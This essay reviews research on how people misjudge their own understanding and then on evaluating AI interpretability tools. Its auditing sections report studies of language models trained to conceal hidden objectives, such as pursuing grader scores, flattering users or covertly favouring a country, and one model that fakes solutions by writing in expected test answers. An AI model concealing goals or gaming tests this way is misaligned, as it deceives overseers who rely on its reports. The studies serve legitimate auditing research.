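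Griffin and colleagues told some readers to expect a memory test, others to expect a test of whether they could connect the ideas in a text, and a third group nothing about the test. Readers who expected a memory test, or were told nothing, gave ratings that predicted their memory scores better than their scores on questions about what the text implied. Readers who expected to connect ideas gave ratings that predicted their scores on those questions better than their memory scores.

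This instruction also worked without sample questions, and even when readers heard it after they had finished reading. By then it was too late to change how they read, so it must have changed how they judged their understanding. In a fourth experiment, it helped even though readers were already improving their judgments by explaining the texts to themselves. Griffin and colleagues think readers could apply the same expectation to any new text, whereas a special exercise probably improves their judgment only of the texts they use it on.

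### Why waiting helps

*Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy* (Thiede and Anderson, 2003) reports two experiments in which college students read several texts and summarised each one, either straight away or after reading all the others. The students then rated their comprehension of each text and took a test on it. *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?* (Anderson and Thiede, 2008) reports that, among 87 students, only summaries written after a delay made such ratings more accurate. *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003) reports an experiment in which listing five keywords that captured the essence of a text had the same effect. Students who listed them after a delay also used their time better when they went back to study.

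Metacomprehension accuracy averages about 0.27 when readers have no help. It has risen to about 0.6 in experiments where readers summarized the text after a delay or explained it to themselves while reading. At 0.6, a student choosing which of two chapters to reread would pick the wrong one about one time in five, compared with more than one time in three at 0.27.

The delay matters because students still remember the wording of a text right after reading it, so they can write a decent summary without having understood much. They may then mistake the ease of writing it for comprehension. Wording fades faster than the general meaning, so students who wait have to write the summary from their mental model of the subject, and they get stuck where that model has a gap. This resembles the experiments with word pairs, where people judged their memory much more accurately once they could no longer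 see the second word.

Delaying a summary can help students judge their comprehension more accurately without changing how they judge it. Griffin and colleagues describe an experiment in which students reported relying on how much they could recall, whether they had written their summaries early or late, but the delay made recall a better guide to comprehension.

Waiting alone is less reliable. *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension* (Wiley, Griffin and Thiede, 2005) reports that delaying the ratings made them more accurate in one experiment and less accurate in another. Someone who waits but writes nothing can still judge their understanding by how familiar the subject is. The exercises don't always work either. In an experiment with 213 undergraduates, those who listed keywords after a delay overestimated their learning less than those who listed them immediately, but didn't restudy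 any more effectively. In another experiment, delayed summaries had no benefit for either of the two texts.

### Applying an explanation to a new case

Students can come away from a video feeling that they understand a subject because they never had to use what they heard. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether a task afterwards would help. Trainee primary school teachers in Germany watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video explaining ideas about energy, such as that it can change form but the total stays the same. Some then had 30 minutes to apply these ideas to new cases, such as a car driving uphill. In a second study, another group only had to repeat the ideas and examples from the video.

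| Group | Felt understanding after the video (1 to 5) | Felt understanding after the task | Test score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: new cases (88) | 3.60 | 3.30 | 0.49 |
| Study 1: video only (96) | 3.59 | no task | 0.50 |
| Study 2: new cases (30) | 3.57 | 3.21 | 0.57 |
| Study 2: repeating the video (36) | 3.70 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Study 2: video only (35) | 3.57 | no task | 0.49 |

In the first study, students who worked on new cases became about 0.7 standard deviations less confident but scored no better on the test than students who only watched the video. Both groups got about half the questions right, so the lower confidence was probably more realistic. In the second study, working on new cases lowered confidence more than repeating the video did.

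Some of the fall may have come from the questionnaire. After the task, some questions were about the task instead of the video, so a student who found the video clear and the task hard would have given lower ratings even if their view of their own understanding hadn't changed. People's ratings can also fall just because they answer the same questions twice, and the video-only groups didn't rate themselves a second time in the same session.

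The evidence that the task helped students judge how much they understood is weaker. In the first study, the correlation between felt understanding and test scores was 0.36 with the task and 0.21 without it, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. About a month after the second study, the correlation was 0.50 among students who had done either task and 0.03 among those who had only watched the video. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer conclude that the video-only students had kept their illusion. But only 48 of the 101 students took part in the follow-up, and the video-only group's average rating of their understanding had fallen to 2.49, the lowest of the three groups. That group had also known the least about energy before the video.

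People can become less confident in their understanding without learning where their mistake is. A student who rates their understanding of three topics 5, 4 and 3, and then lowers every rating by one, still doesn't know any better which topic to study again. An explanation exercise can easily have this effect, since explaining one device also lowers people's ratings of others. Seeing the right answers can show people which questions they got wrong. In Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment, the online participants' ratings fell clearly only when they saw their scores.

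### Planting the answer

Researchers who study a trained network seldom have the right answers to check theirs against. One solution is to train a network to have a hidden behaviour and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it, and to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate how often investigators succeed, and nobody can repeat the exercise once they know the objective.

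Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, using four training methods for each. This produced 56 models, most of which rarely revealed their behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run.

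With ordinary conversation alone, one of the agent's ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having another AI system write many openings for the language model to continue as plain text. A tool that altered the language model's activations to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, because the language model often confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent then investigated them. These rates may overstate how well the agent understood the language model, since one right guess among ten doesn't necessarily show understanding.

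The agents sometimes had good evidence but failed to connect it with the behaviour, or fitted it into a more familiar explanation. One language model pretended to solve impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool showed activity related to the formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another language model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The agents could read summaries that described this directly, but they concluded that the model was trying too hard to please the user. People might do better or worse than the agents, but a planted answer at least makes such mistakes visible.

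### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers can also check a new explanation of a network against a published one, though the published one may be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain parts of language models that earlier researchers had studied in six tasks. Most of these parts were attention heads, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier word. The agent's explanations agreed with the published ones fairly often, but the team found several reasons not to trust this result.

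Some of the disagreements may not have been errors by the agent. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples and found that the head attended most to the previous word in only 42% of them. An agent that agreed with the published label would have been scored as correct, even though the label was doubtful.

The agent may also have memorised some of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, the language model behind the agent, about one of the tasks, it listed specific attention heads and their supposed functions without running any experiments. The agent had never mentioned recognising this task, and most of its explanations used different words from the original paper, so a reader could easily have thought it had discovered the answers rather than remembered them.

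To test whether the agent was relying only on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced its experimental results with shuffled ones. If it was, its accuracy should not have changed. Accuracy held up well until more than 70% of the results were shuffled, then fell sharply. So the agent did use the evidence, though it may have used its memory as well.

They also tried a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning that heads in the same group were more interchangeable. The researchers' published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups evidently captured something real, but none was very distinct.

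### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

A tool that finds planted behaviours may be of little use on natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 networks that had each learned a narrow behaviour in training. The researchers could often tell the subject of the training from the networks' activations on unrelated text. They think ordinary training, which covers many subjects at once, would leave much weaker traces.

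How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily others can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that each behaviour appeared about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviours with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

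On average, the oracle led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for networks that had learned the behaviour directly. The figure was 16.3% for networks that had learned it by imitating another network's answers, and only 10.8% when the researchers had worked it into an ordinary stage of training, which is more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues used very small language models and harmless habits, so these figures may not apply to larger models, but they show that a tool's success can depend heavily on how the test is set up.

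In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a language model had to explain a short program that picks a random number. It wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 answers. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

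The researchers collected many cases like this and asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit would change the language model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, didn't help the agent predict better than it could from the conversation alone, although all three had helped to find planted behaviours.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour can often be detected because the network activates concepts unrelated to the conversation. In natural cases, the cause is usually something in the conversation, like the word "max", and it is hard to tell whether it matters. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where that link was real. A reader could easily supply the missing link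 and feel that the tool had explained the behaviour.

The experiment left out tools that change a network's activations, because using one would be almost the same as running the test whose result the agent had to predict. It also covered only behaviours that an edit to the text could explain.

### Writing down what would prove you wrong

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers rely too much on intuitive explanations, and should be more sceptical the more intuitive an explanation feels. They want researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could disprove, and they show step by step how to strengthen a weak hypothesis.

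Suppose a researcher is studying a language model and finds that the ten product reviews that activate neuron 90 most are all sarcastic, such as "Great, another charger that lasts a week." She believes the neuron detects sarcasm, and could state this in increasingly useful ways:

1. "Neuron 90 is important for sarcasm." Nothing could prove this wrong, because "important" could mean almost anything.
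2. "Neuron 90 responds to some sarcastic sentences." This could be false, but a neuron that responds to all complaints would also pass.
3. "Switching off neuron 90 makes the language model worse at recognising sarcasm." This is a definite claim about what the neuron does.
4. "Switching off neuron 90 harms the recognition of sarcasm more than the recognition of sincere praise, and does most harm on the sentences that activate it most. If many neurons share the job, removing their shared pattern will do more harm than switching off neuron 90."

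The last version also includes what she should see if a rival explanation is right. Before looking at any more data, she should write down what she counts as sarcasm, which sentences she will use, what result she expects, and what result would make her give up the idea. Otherwise she could explain away every failure by deciding the sentence wasn't sarcastic.

She can then start with the cheapest test. The costs here are rough guesses:

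| Test | Cost | What she would probably see if she were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sentences that activate the neuron most in novels, news and online chats, and some that activate it moderately | Half an hour | A different pattern in each collection, or many sincere sentences |
| Write 40 pairs of short texts in which the same words are sarcastic in one and sincere in the other | An afternoon | The sarcastic text activates the neuron more in only about 20 pairs |
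| Repeat this with random mixtures of neurons, and as a null control in a network with random weights | A day | Many of them do as well as neuron 90 |
| Switch the neuron off, then force it on | Several days | Sarcasm is affected no more than when she does the same to other neurons |
| Plant a sarcasm detector in another network and look for it with the same method | Weeks | The method misses it, or finds one in a network that has none |

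The first test could catch a mistake like the one about BERT's neuron 221 and song titles.

For the second test, one pair might be "The train was two hours late. Great service!" and "The train was two minutes early. Great service!" She should compare the activations on "Great service!", which is the same in both. The neuron might still be responding to complaints, so she also needs texts like "The train was two hours late. Terrible service!" If these activate it just as much, the neuron detects complaints.

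She could decide in advance that the neuron must respond more strongly to the sarcastic text in at least 28 of the 40 pairs. A neuron unaffected by sarcasm would reach 28 by chance less than 1% of the time. One that responds more strongly to the sarcastic text 80% of the time would fall short about 4% of the time. This test works if she chose neuron 90 before writing the pairs. If she tried the pairs on 10,000 neurons that were all unaffected by sarcasm, about 83 would pass by chance, and she could pick one of those and wrongly feel sure that it detects sarcasm.

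Switching off the neuron tests whether the network relies on it, which it may not do even if the neuron responds to sarcasm. In 2017, researchers found a neuron that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative, but Leavitt and Morcos report that removing it was later found to have little effect on the network's ability to judge this. If switching off neuron 90 changes nothing, the researcher should give up the claim that the network depends on it. She can't suggest that other neurons took over unless she then tests them too.

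The fifth test checks her method rather than neuron 90, so it is worth doing mainly if she plans to use the method on many neurons. Even success wouldn't prove that the method works on natural mechanisms. In a tiny network, she might instead be able to use her explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, as Wu and colleagues did, but nobody can yet do that for a large language model.

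When she should stop testing depends on how she wants to use the explanation. If she is only labelling neurons so colleagues can search them, the first two tests may be enough. If she wants to use neuron 90 to filter sarcastic messages, she should measure how well it works on the messages she will receive, and may never need to switch it off. She does need to switch it off before saying that the language model uses it to recognise sarcasm.

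She should also stop as soon as a test gives the result she had said would prove her wrong. She might then suspect, perhaps correctly, that the neuron detects only sarcasm about trains. But she would need to write 40 new pairs to test this, because she got the idea from the old ones.
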